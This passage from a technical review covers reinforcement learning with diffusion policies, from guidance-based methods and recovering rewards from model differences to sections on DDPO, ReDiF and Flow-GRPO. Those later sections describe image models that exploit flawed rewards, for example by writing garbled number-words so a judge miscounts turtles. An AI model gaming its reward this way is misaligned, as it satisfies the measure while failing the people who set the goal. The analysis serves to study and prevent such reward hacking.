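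All the methods had a setting that Frans and colleagues tuned separately for each task. Weighted regression and FQL had to be retrained for every value, while CFGRL was trained once and then tried with five values of w. Choosing the best value still required testing the policy on the task, which is easy in a simulator but can be slow or risky on a real robot.

CFGRL can also do without a critic by using a goal as the label. In goal-conditioned cloning, the program picks a state that the demonstrator reached later and trains the policy to reproduce the recorded action given that state as its goal. Actions that often lead to a goal then become more probable when the network receives that goal:

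π(a|s,g) ∝ ν(a|s) · p(g|s,a)

This is CFGRL with w = 1. A higher w raises p(g|s,a) to that power. If two equally common actions lead to the goal 20% and 10% of the time, a policy trained by ordinary cloning chooses the better one twice as often as the other, and with w = 3 it chooses it eight times as often. Unlike yes/no labels, these probabilities are graded, so changing w changes the ideal policy.

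Frans and colleagues used w = 3 for all the goal-reaching tasks. On visual-cube-single, in which a robot arm moves a cube using camera images, success rose from 13% without guidance to 37% with it. In a giant point maze, it rose from 4% to 30%. With two cubes, however, success fell from 10% to 7%, and on the hardest puzzles it stayed at zero.

After training, an operator can change w in either version, and setting w to 0 recovers the imitator. In the goal version, the operator can also change the objective by supplying a different goal, as long as the training data cover it. In the critic version, the labels record one critic's judgments, so a new reward requires training a new critic, relabeling the data and retraining the policy.

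### π*0.6: advantage as a text input

The robotics company Physical Intelligence applied advantage labels to a much larger system, π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). This vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written command and outputs robot movements. A language model with 4 billion parameters handles the images and text, and a further 860 million parameters generate chunks of actions by flow matching.

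A separate value network estimates how many more steps the robot needs to complete the task. Each step carries a penalty of 1 and failure a large penalty, so the objective is to succeed quickly. When training on a robot's own experience, the program computes the advantage by comparing two estimates 50 steps apart. If the estimate falls from 300 remaining steps to 240, the robot has made 60 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, for an advantage of +10. If it falls only to 270, the advantage is −20.

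The program then adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's text input, and sometimes leaves the label out. When a person takes over to correct the robot, the person's actions always count as positive. At run time, the robot normally acts with the positive label and w = 1, and doesn't need the value network.

Amin and colleagues also gave each task its own threshold for a positive label instead of always using zero. In the three-action example, a threshold of 2 would label only the excellent action positive, and the conditioned policy would always choose it. In theory, no value of w could do that. The researchers found that a high w pushed the robot toward the edge of what it had learned and could make its movements too aggressive, so they relied mainly on the threshold and used moderate weights, such as 1.5 to 2.5, where those helped. The threshold was the more dependable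 control, but it acts through the training labels, so an operator can't change it without retraining the policy.

Training began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For each task, the robots then made attempts, people judged whether they had succeeded, and Amin and colleagues retrained both networks on all the data for that task. They restarted each round from the pretrained weights, which they found useful for avoiding drift. The reference policy still shifts between rounds, because a growing share of the data comes from already improved policies.

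In tests on real robots, successes per hour more than doubled for making espresso and for folding varied laundry, and failures fell by about half. Success exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The baseline for these comparisons is the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations, so they measure the combined benefit of the robots' own experience and the advantage labels. They don't show what raising w adds.

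Amin and colleagues tested whether training could remove a specific fault. They laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

Training with advantage labels also worked much better than weighted regression or a version of PPO when all three used the same laundry data. The comparison put PPO at a disadvantage because it works best with new data from the current policy. Amin and colleagues had to limit its updates tightly to keep training stable, so the result is weak evidence of how DPPO would perform with a fast simulator.

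An operator can change the label, the weight and the written command without retraining, but not what "positive" means. For instance, the value network assigns lower values when a task takes longer, so the labels favor speed. Making the robot act gently rather than quickly would require a different reward and new labels.

### DSRL: choosing the starting noise

DSRL leaves the diffusion policy's weights alone. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*. It relies on samplers that add no noise during denoising, so that the state s and the starting noise z fully determine the action:

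a = F(s, z)

DSRL trains a small network, the noise policy, to choose the starting noise z, which is normally random. If half of all starting noises lead the robot left around an obstacle and half lead it right, the noise policy can learn to pick one that leads right.

The frozen diffusion policy is part of the noise policy's environment. The noise policy outputs z, the diffusion policy turns z into a robot action, and the environment returns a reward, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the noise policy. No gradient has to pass back through the denoising chain, which avoids the long backward pass of Diffusion-QL.

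Wagenmaker and colleagues also developed a version that needs about half as much experience in one test. It uses two critics. One learns the value of ordinary actions, Q(s,a), from recorded experience. The other learns to match it for starting noises:

Q_noise(s,z) ≈ Q(s, F(s,z))

The program can generate unlimited examples for this second critic without moving the robot, by drawing noise and running the frozen chain. Many starting noises lead to nearly the same action, so one real attempt provides information about all of them. This version can also learn from offline data, which record actions but not starting noises.

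With DSRL, the robot can only take actions that the frozen policy produces from some starting noise. Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that this limit removes the need for an explicit penalty in offline learning. But it doesn't restrict how often the robot takes each action. If one starting noise in a thousand leads to some action, the noise policy can learn to choose that action every time, which gives a KL divergence from the frozen policy of log 1000, or about 6.9. In the earlier two-action example, always choosing the better action gave a divergence of only 1.6.

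A limit on the size of the noise adds some further restraint. Each component of z must lie between −b and b, with b usually between 1 and 3 online and between 0.5 and 1.5 offline. The diffusion policy has had little training on noise outside the usual range of a Gaussian and may behave unpredictably there. The limit is loose in high dimensions, though. Gaussian noise in d dimensions typically has a length of about √d, while the corners of the permitted box are b√d from the origin, which is 50% farther at b = 1.5.

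DSRL learned quickly enough to train on real robots. The toaster and spoon tasks used π₀, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence with 3.3 billion parameters:

| Task | Random starting noise | Learned starting noise | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a bowl | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | about 40 |
| Turn on a toaster | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 80 |
| Put a spoon on a plate | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 65 |

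The improvement on the spoon task could be chance, but the improvements on the other two tasks are probably too large to be. In simulation, DPPO and other methods needed at least five to ten times as much experience as DSRL to reach similar performance. DSRL did less well when trained only on offline data. Of ten tasks, it scored best on about half and never succeeded on two.

For π₀ in simulation, the starting noise consists of 1,600 numbers, 32 for each of 50 future actions. Wagenmaker and colleagues had the noise policy choose only 32 numbers and repeated them for all 50 actions. This raised success on one task from about 20% to nearly 100%, which suggests that the pretrained model could already do the task and needed only a little steering.

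DSRL can't help if no starting noise leads the policy to the useful behavior. A policy trained on very narrow demonstrations may produce nearly the same action from every starting noise, and Wagenmaker and colleagues have no way to tell in advance how much DSRL can improve a given policy.

An operator can switch DSRL off by drawing the starting noise at random again, which restores the pretrained policy exactly. An operator can also keep several noise policies for different tasks and swap them. But DSRL has no equivalent of w for making the learned objective stronger or weaker, and a new objective requires training another small noise policy. DSRL can work with a model that its users can only query, as long as they can set the starting noise. In the real-robot tests with π₀, however, the noise policy also took some of the large model's internal features as input, which requires more than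 query access.

Basic DSRL needs no critic at run time, but later variants can use one. *OGPO* (2026), which presents a method for fine-tuning the whole policy, also describes a stronger version of DSRL that samples several starting noises and uses a critic to select among them. This version also trains the noise policy to imitate its own past successes.

### Keeping the control during online training

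CFGRL learns from a fixed dataset, and π*0.6 from large batches of recorded attempts. Two other methods use guidance while the policy learns from its own ongoing experience. Their formulas are similar, but the weights in them control different things.

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control*, added guidance to ordinary PPO, without a diffusion model. Their network can receive either the current state or a learned placeholder that carries no information about the state. The program combines the two resulting policies:

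π_w(a|s) ∝ π(a|no state)^(1−w) · π(a|s)^w

For a Gaussian policy, this shifts the average action. If the average action is 0.2 by default and 0.5 for the current state, w = 1.2 gives 0.56. PPO trains the combined policy directly. The normalizing constant's contribution to the gradient cancels because the constant depends only on the state and the average advantage in each state is zero.

The weight w sets how strongly the policy's actions depend on the situation. It doesn't compare good actions with bad ones, or a trained policy with an imitator. At w = 0, the actions don't depend on the situation at all, so this setting is not a safe fallback. The reward shapes both halves of the policy, so no setting of w removes its influence.

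On CartPole, a simple balancing task with a maximum score of 500, raising the weight w from 1 to 20 after 100,000 training steps increased the score from 338 to 459. This may be partly because a large w makes the policy less random. For example, if the default policy is evenly split between two actions and the current state changes the split to 60% and 40%, w = 5 raises the probability of the more likely action to 88%. Always taking the most probable action might give much of the same benefit.

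Continuous control tolerated much smaller changes to w. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged body, the score after a million steps was 2,296 at w = 1, 3,509 at w = 1.2 and 2,254 at w = 1.5. Ordinary PPO scored 3,056, and these figures are all uncertain enough that guidance may not have beaten PPO. The best results came from values close to the w = 1.1 that Qi and colleagues had used in training.

CFG-Policy combines two separate diffusion or flow policies, one frozen and one still learning:

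v = (1 − w) · v_frozen + w · v_trained

Each v is a network's prediction at the current denoising step. For online learning from scratch, the frozen policy is one that Ding and colleagues trained in advance to seek unfamiliar situations. The combined policy collects experience while an existing algorithm updates the other network. This is meant to keep the robot trying varied actions after the trained policy has begun to settle on one.

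This raised the average score in all ten comparisons, across two algorithms and five locomotion tasks. Some gains were small compared with the variation between runs. With QVPO, which weights sampled actions by their value, the score on a running task rose from 11,166 to 12,990, but the original runs had a standard deviation of 5,076. The gain on Ant was large relative to the variation, with the score rising from 7,129 to 7,374 and standard deviations of 61 and 45. The explorer also had 100,000 training steps of its own, which the comparison doesn't include.

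For evaluation, Ding and colleagues set w to 1 and run the trained policy alone. At this setting, guidance is used only during training, and the finished policy has no adjustable objective. An operator could keep the explorer and mix it back in, but that would make the behavior more unusual rather than closer to a demonstrator's.

When CFG-Policy improves a pretrained robot model, w stays adjustable. Ding and colleagues freeze the model, copy the part that generates actions, and train only the copy with PPO. After training, the robot uses both the original part and the copy. Setting w to 0 restores the pretrained model, as switching off the noise policy does in DSRL.

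Ding and colleagues compared CFG-Policy with ordinary PPO fine-tuning on four simulated manipulation tasks, using 64 test scenes for each. With π₀, CFG-Policy picked up a bottle with its cap facing upward in 63 scenes, compared with 53 for PPO, and picked up two bottles in 37 scenes, compared with 28. With the newer π₀.₅, CFG-Policy succeeded in only two more scenes than PPO on each of three tasks, and both methods succeeded in every scene on the fourth. They tried weights of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.98 for CFG-Policy, which gave it more chances to find a good setting.

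The published scores don't show the effect of changing the weight after training. PPO optimizes the copy only as part of a mixture, so at w = 1 the copy would be acting alone for the first time. Lowering the weight from its training value to 0 might return the policy smoothly to its pretrained behavior, but the mixture could also perform worse in between than at either end, for example if its two parts take different routes around an obstacle. An operator can rely on w = 0 and the training weight, but would have to test any other value.

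## Recovering a reward function by comparing two diffusion models

An operator who can strengthen or weaken a trained objective may still not know what it is. Once the critic is gone, the best remaining evidence of the objective is how the policy changed during training. Nuti and colleagues developed a method that converts the difference between two diffusion models into an explicit reward function. Their work comes closest to directly testing whether researchers can recover an objective from a diffusion model's weights.

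### Running the tilt backward

In the ideal case, the calculation is short. Taking the logarithm of the tilted distribution and solving for the critic's value gives

Q(s,a) = λ · log(π⋆(a|s)/ν(a|s)) + λ · log Z(s)

The last term is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when one compares two actions:

Q(s,B) − Q(s,A) = λ · log( [π⋆(B|s)/π⋆(A|s)] / [ν(B|s)/ν(A|s)] )

In the earlier two-action example, training at λ = 0.5 raised the probability of B from 0.2 to 0.65. The odds of B against A therefore rose from 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, which is an increase by a factor of about 7.4. The natural logarithm of that factor is 2, and multiplying it by λ gives 1, the critic's value difference used in training.

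Calculating the value difference requires the original policy as well as the trained one. A trained probability of 0.65 for action B corresponds to a value difference of 1 if the original probability was 0.2, a difference of 0.31 if it was 0.5, and no difference if it was 0.65. If the original probability was 0.9, B is the worse action.

It also needs λ. Without it, we know only that the value difference divided by λ is 2, so the difference could be 1 at λ = 0.5 or 10 at λ = 5. We can still recover the ranking of the actions and the relative sizes of the differences between their values. If the same calculation gives 2 for B and 6 for a third action C, both measured against A, then C's lead over A is three times B's, whatever λ was.

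Knowing the λ set in the training program may not be enough to recover the reward at the right scale. After three rounds of compounding tilts, as in the idealized versions of DPPO and QIPO, the calculation with λ = 0.5 gives a reward difference of 3 instead of 1.

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) applies the same rearrangement to language models and points out that it gives the reward for which the trained model would be exactly optimal. This can differ from the reward the model was trained on, because training may stop early or the network may be unable to represent the ideal policy.

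### From probabilities to gradients

A diffusion policy can't easily supply the probability of an action, but its scores are enough. Rearranging the earlier guidance formula gives

∇Q(s,a)/λ = ∇ log π⋆(a|s) − ∇ log ν(a|s)

Subtracting the original imitator's score for a noisy action from an ideal QIPO policy's score for the same action would give QGPO's guide, which is the gradient of the intermediate value Qᵢ divided by λ.

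Nuti and colleagues define the relative reward of two diffusion models, a base and an expert, as a function ρ(x,t) of a noisy sample x and a noise level t. Adding the gradient of this function to the base model as guidance makes that model behave like the expert. The definition applies to any pair of diffusion models, including pairs trained without a reward.

The paper first proves that exactly one correction makes the base process follow the expert process at every moment, and that this correction is the difference between their non-random parts. The proof assumes that both denoising processes start from the same noise and receive identical random noise along the way. It also assumes that the non-random part of each process changes smoothly enough with its input (Lipschitz continuity). Many different corrections would meet the weaker requirement that the finished samples have the same distribution.

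The correction is a vector at every point, and recovering a reward function means turning it into a single number at every point. If both networks have learned their scores exactly, each score is the gradient of a log-probability, so their difference is a gradient too. One can then set ρ to zero at any starting point and find it elsewhere by integrating the difference along a path. Every path gives the same answer, so ρ is unique up to a constant at each noise level.

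### When no reward function fits exactly

The arrows a real network outputs need not be the gradient of any function. Suppose that, in two dimensions, the difference between two models at the point (x, y) is (1 − y, x). This is a steady push to the right, (1, 0), plus a swirl around the origin, (−y, x). Summing the arrows' components along the path once counterclockwise around a circle of radius 1 gives 2π. If the arrows were the gradient of a reward, this sum would be the change in reward along the path, which must be zero because the path ends where it began. So no reward has these arrows as its gradient.

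Nuti and colleagues therefore look for the gradient field closest to the difference, measured by squared distance. They prove that exactly one exists, as long as the difference has a finite total squared size, and that a smooth reward function can approximate it arbitrarily closely. In the example, the closest gradient field on a disc around the origin is (1, 0), so the recovered reward is x and does not capture the swirl. Guidance with that reward would move the base model only part of the way to the expert.

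The training algorithm finds this projection without any extra step, because it can only ever produce the gradient of a reward network:

1. Take clean trajectories from a dataset and add noise to each, up to a random level t.
2. Run both diffusion models on each noisy trajectory and subtract the base model's score from the expert's.
3. Compute the gradient of the reward network ρ with respect to the noisy trajectory, and adjust the network's weights θ to bring that gradient closer to the difference.

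The loss is

L(θ) = E[‖∇ρ(xₜ,t) − (s_expert(xₜ,t) − s_base(xₜ,t))‖²]

where s is a model's score. The procedure needs no simulator and trains no policy, unlike most earlier methods for inferring rewards from behavior, which alternate between guessing a reward and training a policy on it. A second version doesn't need a dataset either. It runs the denoising chains of both models and, at every step, records what each would do next from the same noisy input.

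For the mazes and robots below, x is a whole trajectory, so ρ scores a plan rather than one action. Nuti and colleagues can get a reward for each step by writing ρ as the average of a smaller function g(s,a,t) over the trajectory. With no noise, g scores a single state and action.

Matching the difference between the two models' predicted next steps worked slightly better than matching the difference between their scores. This rescales the reward, so the guidance weight has to be adjusted to compensate. Nuti and colleagues tuned that weight separately for each task.

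### Finding the goal in a maze

The first experiments used simulated mazes in which a policy steers a ball by accelerating it. For each of four mazes, Nuti and colleagues trained a base model on trajectories between random starting points and goals. They then trained eight experts per maze, each on trajectories to one fixed goal. They extracted a reward for each of the 32 experts five times, using different random seeds.

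To check a reward, Nuti and colleagues averaged its predictions over the short stretches of trajectory that passed through each cell of the maze. In 78% of the 160 cases, the cell with the highest average was within one cell of the expert's true goal. Accuracy was similar in large and small mazes. They give a margin of error of 6.4 percentage points, but this treats all 160 cases as independent. If the five rewards for each expert usually agree, there are effectively only 32 independent tests, and the margin is about 14 points.

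A simple classifier given only the predicted reward could also tell whole expert trajectories from base trajectories, with an average accuracy of 84% and a range of 65% to 97% across individual goals.

A tougher test is to train a new policy on the recovered reward, since the policy will exploit its errors. Policies trained this way with PPO earned, on average, 74% as much true reward as policies trained on the true reward. The figure was about 80% in the two smaller mazes and about 67% in the two larger ones. A random policy earns almost nothing, so the recovered rewards were clearly useful, though considerably less so than the true reward.

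### Steering weak runners

In the locomotion experiments, the base models learned from low-scoring D4RL data and the experts from expert data. Nuti and colleagues then used each recovered reward to guide the base model. For comparison, they also tried guidance from a classifier that they had trained to distinguish base trajectories from expert ones:

| Task | Base model alone | Guided by the classifier | Guided by the relative reward |
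|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 30.38 | 30.41 | 31.65 |
| Hopper | 24.67 | 25.12 | 27.04 |
| Walker2d | 28.20 | 27.98 | 38.40 |
| Mean | 27.75 | 27.84 | 32.36 |

The relative reward helped on every task, but about three quarters of the total gain came from Walker2d. A perfect relative reward would have turned the base model into the expert, which should score about 100 on this scale. The guided models closed only a small part of the gap between the two. The discarded swirl, errors in all three networks, and the scarcity of good running in the base model's data may explain some of the shortfall.

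The classifier failed even though, in theory, it has the same target. The log-odds of an ideal classifier equal the log of the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which is the relative reward up to a constant. But a classifier can separate bad running from good running using any obvious difference, and its gradient may then contain little information about how to improve. Training on the gradients avoids this problem.

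The recovered rewards also transferred to better base models that had not been used to extract them. Guiding these models with the rewards raised their mean score from 71.44 to 78.78. The classifier did much better here than before, reaching 75.65, and beat the recovered reward on HalfCheetah.

### Two models with the same weights

The last experiment compared Stable Diffusion, an image generator with 859 million parameters, with Safe Stable Diffusion, a variant that produces fewer violent, hateful or otherwise disturbing images. Nuti and colleagues used 4,703 prompts that tend to make the original model produce such images. They generated one image per prompt with each model, in the compressed form that the models denoise, and trained a reward network on the differences between the models' denoising steps.

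The network's scores separated the two models' images with over 90% accuracy, though nobody had trained it to classify them. Within a batch, the highest-scoring image was typically harmless and the lowest-scoring one disturbing. The method appears to have uncovered a preference for safe images in the safer model.

However, Safe Stable Diffusion has the same weights as Stable Diffusion. It differs only in its sampling program, which pushes each denoising step away from a list of unwanted concepts as well as toward the prompt. Everything the relative reward captured came from this code outside the network, so a relative reward can't show that an objective is in a model's weights.

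The maze experts have different weights from their base models, but they were trained by imitating trajectories that happened to end in the same place, not with a reward. Their relative rewards peak at that place because the experts go there more often than the base models do. This would be true whether an expert plans a route to a goal or has only learned what the recorded trajectories look like.

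Better experiments wouldn't remove this limit. The distribution of an ideal diffusion model's finished samples fully determines its scores at every noise level. Two ideal models that produce the same distribution of trajectories therefore have the same relative reward, even if their internal computations differ. A relative reward describes a difference in behavior but can't show whether an internal goal produced that behavior.

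### Recovering rewards from a single policy

Testing the method on a policy fine-tuned by reinforcement learning would at least show whether it recovers a reward that training actually put into the weights. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test for diffusion policies. The closest work uses either policies trained by imitation or other kinds of models.

In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build on the same idea but compare a diffusion policy with a simple assumed reference policy, such as a uniform distribution over actions, instead of with a second trained model. They train a critic whose gradient matches the policy's score minus the reference's score, then work out the reward from the critic.

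In the two-action example, with a uniform reference and λ = 0.5, the trained policy chooses B with probability 0.65, so B's recovered reward is 0.31 higher than A's. The original imitator chooses B with probability 0.2, so B's recovered reward is 0.69 lower than A's, even though no reward has influenced that policy. Under this assumption, the demonstrators' habit of choosing A counts as a judgment that A is better. This is reasonable if the demonstrators are experts, as they are in Chen and colleagues' experiments. For a policy fine-tuned from mediocre demonstrations, the recovered reward would mix the fine-tuning objective with the demonstrators' habits.

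Working out the reward raises a further problem. Chen and colleagues prove that even a perfect score determines Q only up to an unknown amount b(s) in each state, because adding the same amount to every action's value doesn't change which action is better. As a result, the rewards

R(s,a) and R(s,a) + b(s) − γ · b(s′)

lead to the same policy. Suppose b is 10 inside a doorway and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.99. Under the second reward, stepping into the doorway costs 9.9 extra, and stepping out again one moment later earns 10 extra, which discounting reduces to 9.9. The two cancel, so the robot has no reason to act differently. Anyone who reads the second reward literally, though, will conclude that the robot dislikes doorways.

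Chen and colleagues choose among these rewards by looking for the b(s) that keeps rewards small across the recorded data, and they fix the value at zero once a task has ended. On six sets of simulated tasks, the recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 and an average rank correlation of 0.85 with the true ones. Both averages were higher than those of the eight other methods they tried. Leaving out b(s) made the results worse throughout.

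### Recovering rewards after reinforcement learning

The closest tests on models trained by reinforcement learning involve language models. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each of five known reward models, then tried to reconstruct each reward from the model's outputs before and after training. They gave a reward network five responses to the same prompt, one from the fine-tuned model and four from the original, and trained it to pick out the fine-tuned model's response.

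The two-action example shows why this works. Suppose one policy produced A and the other produced B, and we want to know which policy produced which action. B is 0.65/0.2 = 3.25 times as likely under the trained policy as under the original, and A is 0.35/0.8 = 0.44 times as likely. The probability that the trained policy produced B is 3.25/(3.25 + 0.44), or 88%. The log-odds are 2, the same as the reverse calculation gave before multiplying by λ.

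The reconstructed rewards ranked responses much as the true rewards did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. When Beigi and colleagues retrained the original model with a reconstructed reward, the new model was hard to tell apart from the first fine-tuned model. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the new model's responses in 46% to 49% of comparisons. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same policy and aim only to find one that explains the change in behavior.

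An earlier study, *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), fitted rewards to small language models that PPO had trained to avoid toxic text, saving a candidate reward after each of 60 rounds. Eight candidates for the smaller model separated toxic from harmless text about equally well but scored it differently. Some relied mainly on large penalties for toxic text, and others mainly on large rewards for harmless text. Part of this variation is only a shift or a change of scale, which wouldn't affect how the candidates rank texts.

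These results make it plausible that the relative reward of a fine-tuned diffusion policy would resemble its training reward, at least if training used a KL penalty. Policies trained with DPPO would be a harder case because DPPO has no such penalty, and therefore no fixed λ. The NCDPO paper also found that policy gradients can make a diffusion policy's noise predictions inconsistent with the actions it produces. The difference between two networks' predictions may then not be the gradient of any value.

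Freezing the early denoising steps causes a similar mismatch. The trained and original policies are identical at those noise levels, so the method would find a flat reward there. With an exactly tilted policy, it would recover the gradient of Qᵢ. Contrasting finished actions, as Beigi and colleagues do with text, would avoid both problems because it needs only samples from the two policies.

Hamidieh and colleagues studied diffusion models after reinforcement learning but didn't extract rewards from them. They fine-tuned 13 copies of Stable Diffusion with DDPO, each on a different reward, such as sharpness, symmetry or a predicted aesthetic score. They then held out each copy in turn and tried to reproduce its denoising steps with a weighted sum of the other 12 copies' predictions. On average, the weighted sum achieved 67% of the held-out copy's gain in reward. Because they fitted the sum's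 weights to the held-out copy itself, the experiment measures how much the models' changes overlap. They used only three prompts.

Hamidieh and colleagues measured that overlap more thoroughly in ten language models, each trained on a different reward model. The other nine rewards typically explained 50% of the variation in the tenth, but the changes in the other nine models' probabilities explained 88% of the variation in the tenth model's changes. The trained models were more alike than their rewards, which suggests that substantially different rewards can produce similar behavior. The less a difference between two rewards affects behavior, the more accurately one would have to measure the policies to recover it.

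## DDPO: an image model that exploited its reward

Reinforcement learning trains a reward's flaws into a model's weights along with the reward itself. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example. The paper introduced DDPO, the policy gradient method for image models that preceded DPPO, and used it to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4. Like DPPO, DDPO treats each denoising step as a decision. It rewards only the finished image.

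Black and colleagues tried four rewards. The first favored images with small JPEG files, and the second favored images with large ones. The third came from a network trained on 176,000 human ratings to predict how beautiful people would find an image. The fourth measured how well the image matched its prompt. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, described each image in a sentence, and a language model scored how fully the description covered the prompt.

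At first, the training worked as intended. The original model never produced images that matched some prompts, such as a dolphin riding a bike, but the fine-tuned model improved on them by learning from related prompts. Training for beauty on 45 kinds of animals also raised the scores of images of other animals and, to a lesser degree, everyday objects. Nearly all the images in the prompt-matching runs became more cartoon-like, although style wasn't explicitly part of the reward. Black and colleagues suggest that LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily.

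With more training, the model began to over-optimize, meaning its reward kept rising while its images became less useful. When rewarded for large files, it eventually produced pure noise. On prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, it learned to write something like the number in the image. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". The text misled LLaVA about the number of turtles, so the image scored well despite showing the wrong number.

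These two failures have different causes. The file-size reward measured file size correctly, and noise does make files larger, but the reward left out everything else that people want from an image. The counting reward was aimed at something sensible, but its judge made mistakes on an unusual kind of image, so a more accurate judge would fix only this second failure.

Black and colleagues also trained a model on one learned reward and checked it with another. For "four wolves in the park", one of four prompts, the second score began to fall within 25,000 reward evaluations, though they did not consider the decline severe. They had no general remedy, so for the images they displayed, they looked through each model's saved versions and picked the last one from before the model deteriorated.

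Training also raised the reward more than guidance did. For the prompt "wolf", the average beauty score was 5.95 for the original model, 6.14 with a guide and 6.63 after DDPO. The test used only one prompt and one guidance method, but it suggests that fine-tuning can optimize a flawed reward more strongly than a guide does.

### Why the reward hides the turning point

A learned reward, like a critic, is most reliable near its training data. Fine-tuning can move the model's images away from that data and toward ones whose reward is mistakenly high.

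Suppose a prompt asks for six turtles. The original model draws six in 20% of its images. One image in a thousand has the wrong number of turtles and a caption resembling "six", and the rest are simply wrong. The judge gives a correct image 1, a wrong image 0 and a captioned image 1.5. Repeatedly tilting the distribution with λ = 0.5 gives:

| Rounds of training | Correct images | Captioned images | Average reward |
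|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 64% | 0.9% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 90% | 3% | 0.95 |
| 4 | 78% | 21% | 1.11 |
| 6 | 33% | 67% | 1.33 |
| 8 | 6% | 94% | 1.47 |

The reward rises in every round, but the share of correct images falls after the second. The reward curve doesn't show this decline, so detecting it requires a separate measure of quality. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same compounding to explain why reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) gets worse when training repeatedly replaces its reference model.

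### Exposure to the reward's errors

DDPO and DPPO use only the reward's value for each sample. Methods that backpropagate through the reward, as Diffusion-QL does with its critic, also use its gradient. In *ReDiF*, Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) argue that these methods are more vulnerable to errors in the reward because they follow its gradient exactly, even in directions that raise the score without improving the image.

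For example, suppose the reward rises with a slope of 1 as an image improves, but a fine ripple moves it up or down by up to 0.01, with a slope of up to 10. At most points, the reward's gradient mainly reflects the ripple. A policy gradient compares images much farther apart than the ripple's waves, and the ripple changes the difference in their scores by at most 0.02.

This protection has limits. Tighkhorshid and colleagues note that if both methods use the same noisy denoising chain, their gradients are the same on average and differ only in how much they vary between samples. A policy gradient can also find any flaw in the reward that is large enough for some sampled images to land in it, as DDPO did with captions.

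ReDiF trains an image model to reach in a few denoising steps what a slower model does in many. Its reward is the similarity between the two models' images, as measured by encoders, which are pretrained networks that summarize an image's content. Tighkhorshid and colleagues compared policy gradients with backpropagation using the same rewards, starting weights and training budget. The table gives their FID scores, which measure how far generated images are from real ones in their overall statistics (lower is better):

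| Images and reward | Policy gradient | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one encoder | 18.8 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet, four encoders | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| COCO, one encoder | 27.4 | 31.8 |
| COCO, four encoders | 26.4 | 29.6 |

The policy gradient did better each time, although the ImageNet results varied a lot between runs. The backpropagation version also used a chain without added noise and skipped part of the backward pass to save memory, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from exposure to the reward's errors.

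ReDiF's policy-gradient training also over-optimized its reward. When Tighkhorshid and colleagues extended a 20-epoch run to 50 epochs, artifacts had appeared by epoch 35 without lowering the reward. Some changes to an image don't affect an encoder's output, so training can introduce them without penalty. Using several encoders reduces the number of such changes, but the researchers still needed a separate FID measurement to decide how long to train.

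### Flow-GRPO with and without a KL penalty

Image models have become much better at counting since DDPO. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using an object detector to score its images. The model's accuracy on counting prompts rose from 50% to 95%. Training on prompts for two to four objects also raised its accuracy on prompts for five or six from 13% to 48%.

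Flow-GRPO generates a group of images for each prompt and compares them with one another:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

It adds noise to the flow model's steps, with a correction that preserves the distribution at each noise level, and then uses PPO's clipped update. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar training loop for flow policies that choose actions.

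Dividing by the standard deviation gives rewards of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 the same advantages as rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. So once nearly all the images score well, small errors in the reward can affect updates as strongly as large differences in quality did earlier.

Liu and colleagues trained models with and without a KL penalty that kept them close to the original model. They then measured image quality and predicted human preference on separate, varied prompts:

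| Training | Accuracy on the trained task | Image quality (DeQA) | Predicted preference (ImageReward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63% composition, 59% text | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Composition, no penalty | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Composition, KL penalty | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Drawing text, no penalty | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Drawing text, KL penalty | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |

Composition means drawing the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. On both tasks, the penalty prevented most of the loss in quality and lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

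A third experiment rewarded predicted human preference. Without the KL penalty, the quality scores stayed high, but the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave almost identical results. Scores for individual images don't measure this loss of variety. The penalty prevented it and lowered the preference reward only slightly, from 23.41 to 23.31.

Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty and early stopping have different effects in real training. With a well-chosen penalty, their model matched the reward of the unpenalized one while preserving image quality. Black and colleagues had cited work by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton suggesting that a penalty might in practice do no more than stopping early. The two are equivalent in the turtle example, where stopping after two rounds at λ = 0.5 gives the same distribution as a fixed penalty with λ = 0.25. They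 probably differ in real training because a real network also changes in ways that don't affect the reward, and the penalty discourages those changes throughout training.

The penalty made training take longer, and Liu and colleagues still saw reward hacking on some prompts.

### Centered reward distillation

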